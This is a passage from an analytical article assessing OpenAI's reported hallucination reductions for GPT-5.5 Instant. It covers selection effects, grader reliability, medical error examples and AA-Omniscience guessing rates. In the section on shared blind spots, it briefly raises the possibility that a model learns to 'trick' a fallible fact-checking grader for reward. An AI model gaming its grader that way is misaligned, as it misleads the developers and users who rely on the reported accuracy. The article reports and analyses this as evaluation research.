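A longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more claims, because the extra text could be advice or reassurance. HealthBench also isn't the high-stakes set, and the card doesn't give lengths for legal or financial answers. Still, the HealthBench lengths are much better evidence about medical answers than a reply about a coworker, and they suggest the opposite.

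If the high-stakes answers contained 11% more claims and the error rate fell by 52.5%, the number of false claims per answer fell by about 47%. If instead the number fell by 52.5%, the rate fell by about 57%. On these assumptions, the falls in rate and number differ by only about five percentage points, and the 32% from the earlier example looks unlikely, at least for medicine.

### Conversations that users flagged because a model failed

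OpenAI's other figure, the 37.3% reduction on user-flagged conversations, has a selection problem. Cases chosen because they went badly tend to go better on the next attempt even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong, and users flag the 300 conversations in which it failed. If OpenAI asks the same model those 300 questions again, it will fail on about 90 of them. The error rate on the flagged questions will have dropped from 100% to 30% even though the model hasn't changed.

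OpenAI probably had GPT-5.3 Instant answer the conversations again too, because it took its comparison values from the latest versions of the older models. Both models would then have benefited equally from the luck of a second attempt. That luck would have badly distorted the 37.3% if OpenAI had instead compared GPT-5.5 Instant's new answers with the old answers that users flagged.

Giving the older model a fresh attempt doesn't remove all of the newer model's advantage, however, because each model also has questions it reliably fails on. Two equally good models might each reliably fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, with 60 of those in common. If users flag the older model's 100 failures and both models then answer those questions, the older model fails on all 100 and the newer one on 60. That is an apparent reduction of 40%, which is more than the 37.3%. If the models had 90 failures in common,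 the apparent reduction would be only 10%.

The size of this advantage also depends on which model gave the answers that users flagged. OpenAI says the conversations came from users of its "prior models", which could include several older than GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.3 Instant would have the same advantage on questions flagged because an older model failed them. In the example with 60 shared failures, if half of the 100 flagged questions came from an older model, and GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant each failed 60% of those, GPT-5.3 Instant would fail 80 of the 100 and GPT-5.5 Instant 60. The apparent reduction would shrink from 40% to 25%.

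So selection could in principle account for much of the 37.3%, but the available evidence suggests a smaller effect. thezvi expected only "a small edge" for any new model when discussing the same kind of test for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's August results allow a rough check, because the company tested its next models on both the user-flagged set and the factuality-heavy set, which it did not build from failures. If selection greatly inflated new models' gains, the reduction should have been clearly larger on the flagged set. OpenAI reported reductions of roughly 30% on both sets for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, and roughly 60% on both for GPT-5.6 Sol.

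The check isn't conclusive, because the August baseline was GPT-5.5 Instant, which would have been at little disadvantage if most of the flagged conversations predated it. But the check makes it unlikely that selection produced most of the May figure. A reduction somewhat below 37.3% is a reasonable guess for hard conversations not picked for their failures.

The 52.5% figure is less exposed to this problem. OpenAI describes the high-stakes prompts as difficult questions in three fields, and lists "previous failures" separately from "high stakes scenarios" in the same section of the card. The problem would return only if OpenAI judged difficulty by what its earlier models got wrong, which the card leaves open. A milder form of regression to the mean may still apply, because 52.5% was the highest of the results, and the highest of several measurements is more likely than the others to have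 been raised by luck. With a large set of prompts, luck would add a percentage point or two at most.

### Harmless errors, dangerous errors and omissions

Even a perfectly measured error rate counts all false claims equally. If a model tells a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, that aspirin is always safe to add, the patient could bleed to death, but the error counts the same as giving the wrong year for warfarin's approval.

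Suppose the older model makes 40 false claims, four of them dangerous, and the newer one makes 19, including the same four. The number of false claims has fallen by 52.5%, but the danger to users hasn't changed, and the share of false claims that are dangerous has risen from one in ten to about one in five. The fall would also be 52.5% if the newer model's 19 false claims were all trivial.

OpenAI separated major errors from minor ones when it tested GPT-5, but the May card mentions no such split. OpenAI says it chose high-stakes prompts because correct answers to them are "particularly critical to users", but an answer to a high-stakes question can still contain a trivial error, such as a wrong approval date in an answer about warfarin.

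Neither error rate counts omissions, so an answer can score 0% on both and still leave out something important. If someone with a sudden, extremely severe headache asks which painkiller works fastest, a model can compare ibuprofen and paracetamol accurately without mentioning that such a headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care. A tenant who asks for help with a letter to a landlord can get an accurate summary of the law that leaves out the deadline for replying to the court.

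This matters more if a company is also trying to make answers shorter. In the coworker example, OpenAI preferred the new reply but conceded that the old one was more complete, especially in its section on what not to do. Losing that section matters little in a reply about office chatter, but it may be the most important part of an answer about medicines.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 Instant did not become more accurate on health questions by leaving things out. HealthBench's graders can deduct points when an answer omits something it needed. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for answers over 2,000 characters and adds them for shorter ones. Even after that adjustment, GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on three of the four versions of HealthBench and about the same on the fourth. The gain on the main test was only 1.8 points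 out of 100, much smaller than the 52.5% reduction in false claims, though the two scales measure different things.

Shorter answers can also be complete. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on the main HealthBench test in August were about 400 characters shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and OpenAI scored them higher both with and without the adjustment for length. The May card has no comparable test for law or finance. OpenAI's published results therefore don't show whether GPT-5.5 Instant leaves out details such as a court deadline or a tax penalty more often than its predecessor did.

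## How reliable the automated fact-checking is

The error rates behind the 52.5% figure are based on the claims that an automated grader marked false, so they reflect any mistakes the grader makes, such as accepting a wrong dose or rejecting a correct one.

### How a grader checks an answer

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, include an example in which a user asks whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The model replies that there is normally a fee and that the number to call is 119. A typical grader would check this answer in four steps:

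1. It splits the answer into separate claims, here one about the fee and one about the number.
2. It searches for evidence on each claim.
3. It gives a verdict on each. A page stating that ambulance users in Japan pay nothing makes the claim about the fee false.
4. A program adds up the verdicts from all the answers to calculate the error rates.

Mistakes can start when the grader splits an answer into separate claims. If it leaves out the country and shortens a claim to "Calling an ambulance incurs a fee", an American web page will seem to confirm the claim even if the answer was about another country.

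Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) helped establish this method in *FActScore*. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. When two freelancers checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims. Because checking cost about $4 per biography, the researchers also built automated graders. The best grader for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

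However, a total can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but most of its mistakes were accepting false claims, which made the systems being checked look more accurate than they were. The smaller model, combined with a second method, made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out in the total.

SAFE, a grader from 2024, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model runs five searches and decides whether the results support it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that SAFE sees only the short snippets in the search results. It may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the linked page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

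One study compared three automated graders with two people on about 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with the people 94% of the time on whether a cited source existed, but only 82% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The rates were 98% and 85% for an OpenAI model with web search, and 97% and 88% for the study's own grader, which opens full pages and PDFs. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support. The sample was small, but the results suggest that graders can confirm that a medical guideline exists more reliably than they can check what it recommends.

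### What OpenAI's 75% agreement means

In the GPT-5 tests, people agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims, but the grader may have been right about some of the rest. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is plausible, since someone checking a long list of claims can easily overlook an outdated threshold. But OpenAI didn't report how many of the disagreements the grader got right, or how often two people agreed.

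Raw agreement also depends on how many claims are false. If 10% are false, a grader that marks everything true will agree with a perfect checker 90% of the time while catching no errors. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that three people endorsed between 92% and 99.9% of a grader's verdicts, but describes this as only a limited check because nearly all the labels were the same. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a grader that marks everything true.

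The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the error rates OpenAI published with it. On ordinary conversations, OpenAI's grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims as wrong. Even if people had disputed all of those verdicts, that would explain at most 12.9 points of the 25% disagreement. To account for the rest, people would have had to reject at least 12% of the claims the grader accepted, which doesn't fit OpenAI's finding that the grader identified more errors than people did.

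The claims in the agreement test were therefore probably more difficult overall than those in ordinary answers. If so, readers can't use the 75% figure to work out how far off the published rates were.

### False alarms and missed errors in medical answers

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined a medical grader's mistakes in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked its claims against passages from four European guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the passages, ran each three times, and reviewed all 606 rejected claims by hand.

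Of the 606 claims the grader rejected, only 284 (47%) were hallucinations. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, and the grader was wrong to reject them. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to other sources and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the grader's verdicts and found five errors. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Because the grader accepted far more claims than it rejected, even this small error rate means about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were false.

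If those accepted claims come from the same round of checking as the 606 rejected ones, the grader caught about 39% of all false claims and wrongly rejected about 2% of true ones. The 39% figure is very uncertain because the doctor found only five errors. Using the researchers' 95% confidence interval, it could be from 23% to 75%. Still, the overall share of claims the grader marked false, about 4.1%, would be close to the true share of about 4.9%, because the true claims it rejected partly offset the false ones it missed.

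OpenAI's grader is probably better than GPT-4.1-mini, which is a small, older model. But in the cardiology study, the stronger GPT-5.4 reviewed the same verdicts using the same passages and still repeated 113 of the 235 outright false alarms.

Using several graders may make automated fact-checking more reliable. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families, and counted a claim as false only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with web search, rejected it. In a manual check of 100 answers, this method had a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 3.2%. Those rates match wrongly flagging four of 69 correct answers and missing one of 31 answers with errors.

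Half of those 100 answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that made some blatant mistakes, such as defining stage III pancreatic cancer as cancer that has spread to distant organs. False alarms could matter more for the best models. The graders found errors in 6.0% of GPT-4o's answers, about as many as the 5.8% false-positive rate would produce if every answer were correct.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a study of clinical summaries, a panel of ten language models reached a kappa of 0.81 against the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The panel had an easier task than OpenAI's grader, since it only had to check whether a summary contained particular facts.

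### Subtle errors and true details

Graders are better at detecting inventions than subtle mistakes. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and a physician assessed the same 650 medical samples. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for invented entities but only 0.42 for misapplied medical terms. The five errors that the cardiology grader accepted were also close to correct. In two answers, for example, GPT-5.4 gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

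Checking facts one at a time seems to help a grader catch omissions, at least when it has the source record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared this approach with a grader that read a whole clinical note at once. In six disputed cases, the whole-note grader missed an omission, such as a clindamycin allergy, that the fact-by-fact check caught. A clinician who didn't know which grader gave which verdict sided with the fact-by-fact check in all six.

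A grader's instructions can matter as much as its ability. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer, and compared their verdicts with a human annotator's. A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers, and the two people's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81.

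One set of instructions required the graders to reject anything the reference didn't support, while another required them to reject only contradictions and false details. The human annotator considered 499 of the 900 answers correct. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 381 of those under the first instructions and 76 under the second, but the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 4 to 47.

Many of the false alarms came from true details that the short reference didn't mention. Removing these details from the answers lowered the false-positive rate under the stricter instructions from 52.9% to 23.2%. A grader with web access has much more to compare an answer with, but it may still be unable to confirm some claims. If it rejects them, a model that gives more obscure but correct details will look worse than it is. The hallucination section of OpenAI's May card doesn't include the grader's instructions.

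### Finding the right page, date and country

Niwa and colleagues tested how much the evidence affects a grader. They collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about rumors on Japanese social media, more than a quarter of them about health. Three professional annotators checked each claim, at about $7.50 per claim.

The researchers scored the graders on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaging their performance on true, false and undecidable claims. GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 from memory, 0.77 when given the decisive passage, and 0.70 when it had to find the evidence among up to ten pages. Some smaller models' scores fell much more when they had to choose among pages.

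All six graders were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on background details. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details. GPT-5.1 correctly judged 71% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. If OpenAI's grader has the same weakness, its error rates are least reliable for the claims that users most need to be right.

The correct verdict can also depend on the date. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, including one about whether Japan would abolish a ¥1.1 million gift tax exemption. Telling the graders which date to use significantly changed the scores of three models, but not those of GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Dates could particularly matter for OpenAI's user-flagged set, because it contains older conversations. If a user asked about "this year's" contribution limit in December and a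 model answers the same prompt the following May, the verdict depends on which year the grader assumes.

Jurisdiction causes similar trouble. A landlord generally has 21 days to return a deposit in California and 30 in Texas, so a grader that overlooks the tenant's state may reject a correct deadline. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence only from vetted sites, such as those of the Japanese government and major newspapers. They didn't measure how often graders that search the whole web rely on a page about the wrong country.

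Search can also turn up weak sources. When the pancreatic cancer questions called for references, GPT-5 found the kind of source doctors wanted 83% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often cited generic websites. Those figures come from answering questions, but Gemini was also one of the study's two graders and may have relied on similar sites when checking claims.

### Blind spots that a grader and a model share

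A grader may make the same factual errors as the model it checks, especially if one company trained both on similar data. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 marked 81% of its own answers to one set of questions as correct without search results, and 64% with them. Compared with reference answers, 63% were correct.

When GPT-5.4 reviewed the verdicts in the cardiology study, it failed to reject 50 of the 284 hallucinations, even with guideline passages to consult. It had also written the original answers, so it was partly reviewing its own errors. The researchers didn't test a model from another company, so it isn't clear how many hallucinations GPT-5.4 missed because it was repeating its own mistakes.

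OpenAI probably used one of its own models as the grader in May. If that grader shared factual errors with both Instant models, it would miss those errors in both sets of answers. This would favor GPT-5.5 Instant only if the grader shared more errors with it than with the older model, perhaps because the grader and GPT-5.5 Instant were built from the same generation of technology.

OpenAI warned in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" if doing so earns them a high reward. If OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.5 Instant for passing a similar fact-check, the model may have learned to make fewer false claims, but also to make the kind of false claim that the grader accepts. OpenAI doesn't say in the May card whether it trained the model this way.

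### What grader errors do to a 52.5% reduction

Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If 10% of the older model's claims are false, the grader correctly flags 8% of all claims and wrongly flags 2.7%, so the measured error rate is 10.7%. If 4.75% of the newer model's claims are false, the grader correctly flags 3.8% and wrongly flags about 2.9%, so the measured rate is about 6.7%. The measured reduction is then 38%, although the true reduction is 52.5%.

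The false alarms cause the whole difference. If the grader missed 20% of false claims and never rejected a true one, the measured rates would be 8% and 3.8%, which is still a reduction of 52.5%. False alarms add almost the same amount to both rates, and this matters most when the true rates are low:

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% falls to 0.95% | 4.5% falls to 3.7% | 18% |
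| 10% falls to 4.75% | 10.7% falls to 6.7% | 38% |
| 20% falls to 9.5% | 18.4% falls to 10.3% | 44% |

A grader that is equally unreliable for both models therefore understates the improvement. With these error rates, if the older model's true hallucination rate were 10%, a measured reduction of 52.5% would mean a true reduction of about 73%.

The measured reduction can exceed the true one if the newer model's errors are harder to catch. Suppose the true error rate falls by 30%, from 10% to 7%, because the newer model has stopped inventing drugs but still gets doses slightly wrong. If the grader catches 80% of the older model's false claims but only 50% of the newer model's, and wrongly flags 3% of true claims from both, the measured rate falls by 41%, from 10.7% to about 6.3%.

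Automated grading has both overstated and understated reductions in errors. Min and colleagues had people and ChatGPT grade the same biographies. ChatGPT's error rate was 27% lower than that of InstructGPT, an older model, according to the human graders, and 33% lower according to the automated grader. PerplexityAI, which uses web search, had an error rate 32% lower than ChatGPT's according to the human graders, but only 21% lower according to the automated grader.

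False alarms can also affect one model more than another. Even with the better instructions in Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 27% of Mistral-7B's correct answers but only 9% of Gemma-2-9B's. The human annotator found 25% fewer wrong answers from Gemma than from Mistral, while GPT-5.4 found 36% fewer.

Such effects are unlikely to have produced the whole 52.5% reduction. If both Instant models had a true error rate of 10% and the grader caught 80% of the older model's false claims, it would have to catch only about 24% of the newer model's to produce that reduction. A smaller drop in the share caught could still account for part of it.

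OpenAI could find out whether the 52.5% figure is too high or too low by having experts check random samples of claims from both models, without knowing which model made them. The samples would need to include claims that the grader accepted, since those contain the errors it missed. OpenAI could then calculate, for each model, the share of false claims the grader caught and the share of true claims it wrongly flagged. If these rates were about the same for the two models, the 52.5% would probably be an underestimate. If the grader caught a much smaller share of GPT-5.5 Instant's false claims than of the other model's, it would probably be an overestimate.

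*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) describes a small version of this check. The researchers used an automated grader to help a model correct its answers, which could have raised the system's scores without making its answers more accurate. They therefore had people judge sentences from both the original and the improved system. The grader's judgments matched people's at least as closely on the improved system as on the original, so the researchers concluded that the gain in accuracy was real.

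Checking the May result would require more claims. If 4.75% of GPT-5.5 Instant's claims are false, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 95 false ones. If the grader caught 80% of them, that sample would be large enough to estimate its catch rate to within about eight percentage points. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, checking 2,000 claims from both models would cost about $30,000 in total. Doctors and lawyers would charge more. A cheaper test would be to repeat the grading with a model from another developer. A much smaller reduction would suggest that the 52.5% figure depends on the weaknesses of OpenAI's grader.

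## Outside hallucination tests in 2026 and models that guess when they do not know

OpenAI keeps the prompts behind the 52.5% figure private, so nobody outside the company can rerun its test. Other organizations run their own hallucination tests, and one result seems to contradict OpenAI's. On 23 April 2026, twelve days before GPT-5.5 Instant came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 86% for the related model GPT-5.5 in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

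The 86% figure means that when GPT-5.5 failed to answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. It doesn't mean that 86% of all its answers were false.

### Short questions and no search tool

The 86% comes from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions on law; health; business; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Finance isn't a separate area, but the launch announcement (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) lists taxation among the sub-topics.

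The researchers had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. In one legal example, the model must name the county that contained a 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963.

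Models answer without documents or web search. Their instructions say that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the Arkansas case, "Faulkner County" is correct and "Polk County" is incorrect.

This grader's task is easier than that of OpenAI's grader, because it doesn't have to find the evidence itself. But it can be strict. For example, it is instructed to reject "1.5" when the correct software version is "1.5.0".

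### How 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate fit together

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had recorded. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining questions, or about 37% of the total. The other 6% or so were partially correct or unanswered.

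The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 20, which fits 57 minus 37. It also gives scores of 33 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Combining these with the two models' hallucination rates gives their approximate shares of right and wrong answers:

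| Model | Right | Wrong | Partially correct or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 knew slightly more than Gemini, but gave over half as many wrong answers again.

The hallucination rate can mislead when it is read without accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In the 2025 results, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it got 16% of the questions right. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, the same share as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose hallucination rate was almost twice as high.

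The 86% figure is for GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis tested that model in April at five settings, from xhigh down to no reasoning, but OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as a separate model. A search found no AA-Omniscience result for Instant. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy at the second-highest setting was 56%, close to its accuracy at xhigh. That is little evidence of how often Instant, a different model, guesses at the low setting ChatGPT uses for everyday questions.

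### HalluHard: conversations with citations

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, is closer to how people use ChatGPT than tests that ask for a one-word answer from memory. Its 950 multi-turn conversations cover law, medicine, research and coding. The model has to cite sources within its answers, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source can't be found or doesn't support it.

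A claim fails on HalluHard if the cited source does not support it, even if the source is real. For example, a tenant might ask whether a landlord can keep a deposit because of faded paint, and a model might cite a real court decision that was about water damage. A true statement about deposits would also fail if the model cited an invented case for it, but a grader that checked only the statement would accept it. The same answers can therefore get a higher hallucination rate on HalluHard than on a test like OpenAI's.

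If the tenant then asks for a letter based on that decision, the mistake ends up in the letter. Fan and colleagues used several turns because early errors can spread this way. They found that a model's hallucination rate depended on the turn, the model's capacity, its reasoning effort and the type of data.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Search thus roughly halved the rate, about the same as the 52.5% difference OpenAI reported between two models. Nearly a third of cases still failed with search, so a link beside a claim about a drug or a court deadline does not guarantee that the linked page supports it.

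These results predate GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, and they are for demanding conversations, not ordinary chats.

### Why tests can reward guessing

GPT-5.5 guessed on AA-Omniscience even though its instructions discouraged guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train models to guess by using tests that reward guessing.

Developers train models on text that contains errors and half-truths, but the researchers show that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the text were perfect. Some facts, such as the title of a stranger's dissertation, follow no pattern that a model could learn. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none got the title or the year right.

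A model could still reply that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student who takes an exam with those rules should guess rather than leave a blank. If developers tune a model to do well on such tests, it learns to guess too.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a filing deadline, and a right answer scores one point. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

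More generally, if the chance of being right is p and a wrong answer loses k points, the average score for a guess is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above | Average score at a 30% chance | Average score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.05 | 0.70 |
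| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 |

In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the older o4-mini got slightly more questions right than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but nearly three times as many wrong. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking, with o4-mini scoring −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring −4.

The April results on AA-Omniscience also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, GPT-5.5 ranks first of the three models in the earlier table. If each wrong answer loses half a point, it scores about 39, behind Gemini's 44 but ahead of Claude's 36. If each loses a full point, the penalty Artificial Analysis uses, it ranks third.

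### Objections to the scoring argument

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because some errors are far more dangerous than others. Kalai and colleagues suggest that test instructions should state how confident a model needs to be before it answers. The AA-Omniscience instructions don't set a confidence threshold. They state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but don't give the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

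Heavy penalties for wrong answers also favor models that refuse to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would score zero on their test, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tried in 2025. They suggest that a future version could take off only half a point for a wrong answer.

A penalty also can't help much if a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident that last year's tax threshold still applies will give that figure whether a wrong answer loses one point or nine. Better scoring discourages low-confidence guesses, but it doesn't correct false beliefs.

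The gap between companies is perhaps the best reason to doubt that scoring is the whole explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete on tests that reward accuracy, yet their leading models in April had hallucination rates of 36% and 86%, respectively. Public tests may encourage guessing, but developers can evidently do a good deal to discourage it in training.

The mathematical part of the argument also has limits. In an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is a statement that the source of the training text could contain. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The definition is useful for proving theorems about what a model can learn, but it is a different standard from checking a medical claim against the evidence. Calculating whether to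 guess doesn't depend on this definition, since it requires only the chance of being right and a score for each outcome.

Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the remedy. In the version of its overall Intelligence Index introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucinations another 5%.

### Fewer false claims without more admissions of ignorance

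A model can make far fewer false claims without becoming any more likely to answer "I don't know". Suppose users' questions call for 100 facts. An older model gets 80 right and guesses the other 20 wrongly, while a newer one gets 90.5 right on average and guesses the other 9.5 wrongly. The newer model makes 52.5% fewer false claims, but both have a hallucination rate of 100% by Artificial Analysis' definition, because neither ever declines to answer.

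Something similar happened on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it got more questions right, even though its hallucination rate was higher. In 2025 GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of the total. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the total wrongly, a quarter less. Artificial Analysis also attributed most of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 to greater knowledge, and found only a modest improvement in how often it guessed.

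Web search can have the same effect, since it leaves a model with fewer facts to guess, but the model may still guess when the search finds nothing. In a long answer, a model can also leave out a fact it doesn't know without saying so. It can't do this on AA-Omniscience, because the questions require a specific fact.

Reported hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for a later model first listed a rate of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that followed GPT-5.5 Instant, and then listed 9.4%. Artificial Analysis put Sol's rate at 92%.

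The two companies used different tests, but a model could get both numbers on the same test. If it answered 898 of 1,000 questions correctly, got 94 wrong and declined to answer eight, it would be wrong on 9.4% of all questions and would have guessed on 92% of the 102 it didn't answer correctly. The first number is more useful for judging how often the model is wrong, and the second for judging how likely it is to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

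### AA-Omniscience scores by December 2026

OpenAI's newer models guess less. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% in September and was four points more accurate than Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The most recent rates for OpenAI models are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

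| OpenAI model | Results published | Test version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 1 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh effort) | April 2026 | 1 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max effort) | September 2026 | 1 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | September 2026 | 1 | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max effort) | November 2026 | 1.1 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max effort) | November 2026 | 1.1 | 55% |

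In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Scores from versions 1 and 1.1 of the test are therefore not directly comparable, and the rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models may not mean that the newer one guesses more.

A model can answer more questions correctly without becoming more cautious about the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 set an accuracy record of 67.2% on the old version, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so its net score didn't change.

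Google's models have gone furthest in avoiding guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, from before the release of GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. Those two figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered or partially answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong.

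## Ratings of ChatGPT's health answers from June 2026

Of the three fields in OpenAI's high-stakes set, medicine has by far the most evidence from outside the May test. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's 18 June post *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health policy organization KFF in which 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% (about one in eight US adults) said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

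### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench scores answers against criteria written by physicians, and doesn't count false claims. OpenAI had 262 physicians from 60 countries write 48,562 criteria for what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, about ten for each of 5,000 conversations. According to TechRound, a criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes misleading advice. A language model, originally GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

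Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since he climbed the stairs an hour ago, and asks which antacid works fastest. The criteria might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, and 5 for asking about breathlessness or arm pain, and subtract 8 for advising him to wait. An answer that meets both 5-point criteria but suggests trying an antacid first earns 2 of the 20 points, or 10%. An answer that only compares three antacids accurately earns no points.

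In an example from Digital Health Insights, an answer about an unresponsive neighbor scored 77%, largely because it began with clear advice to call emergency services.

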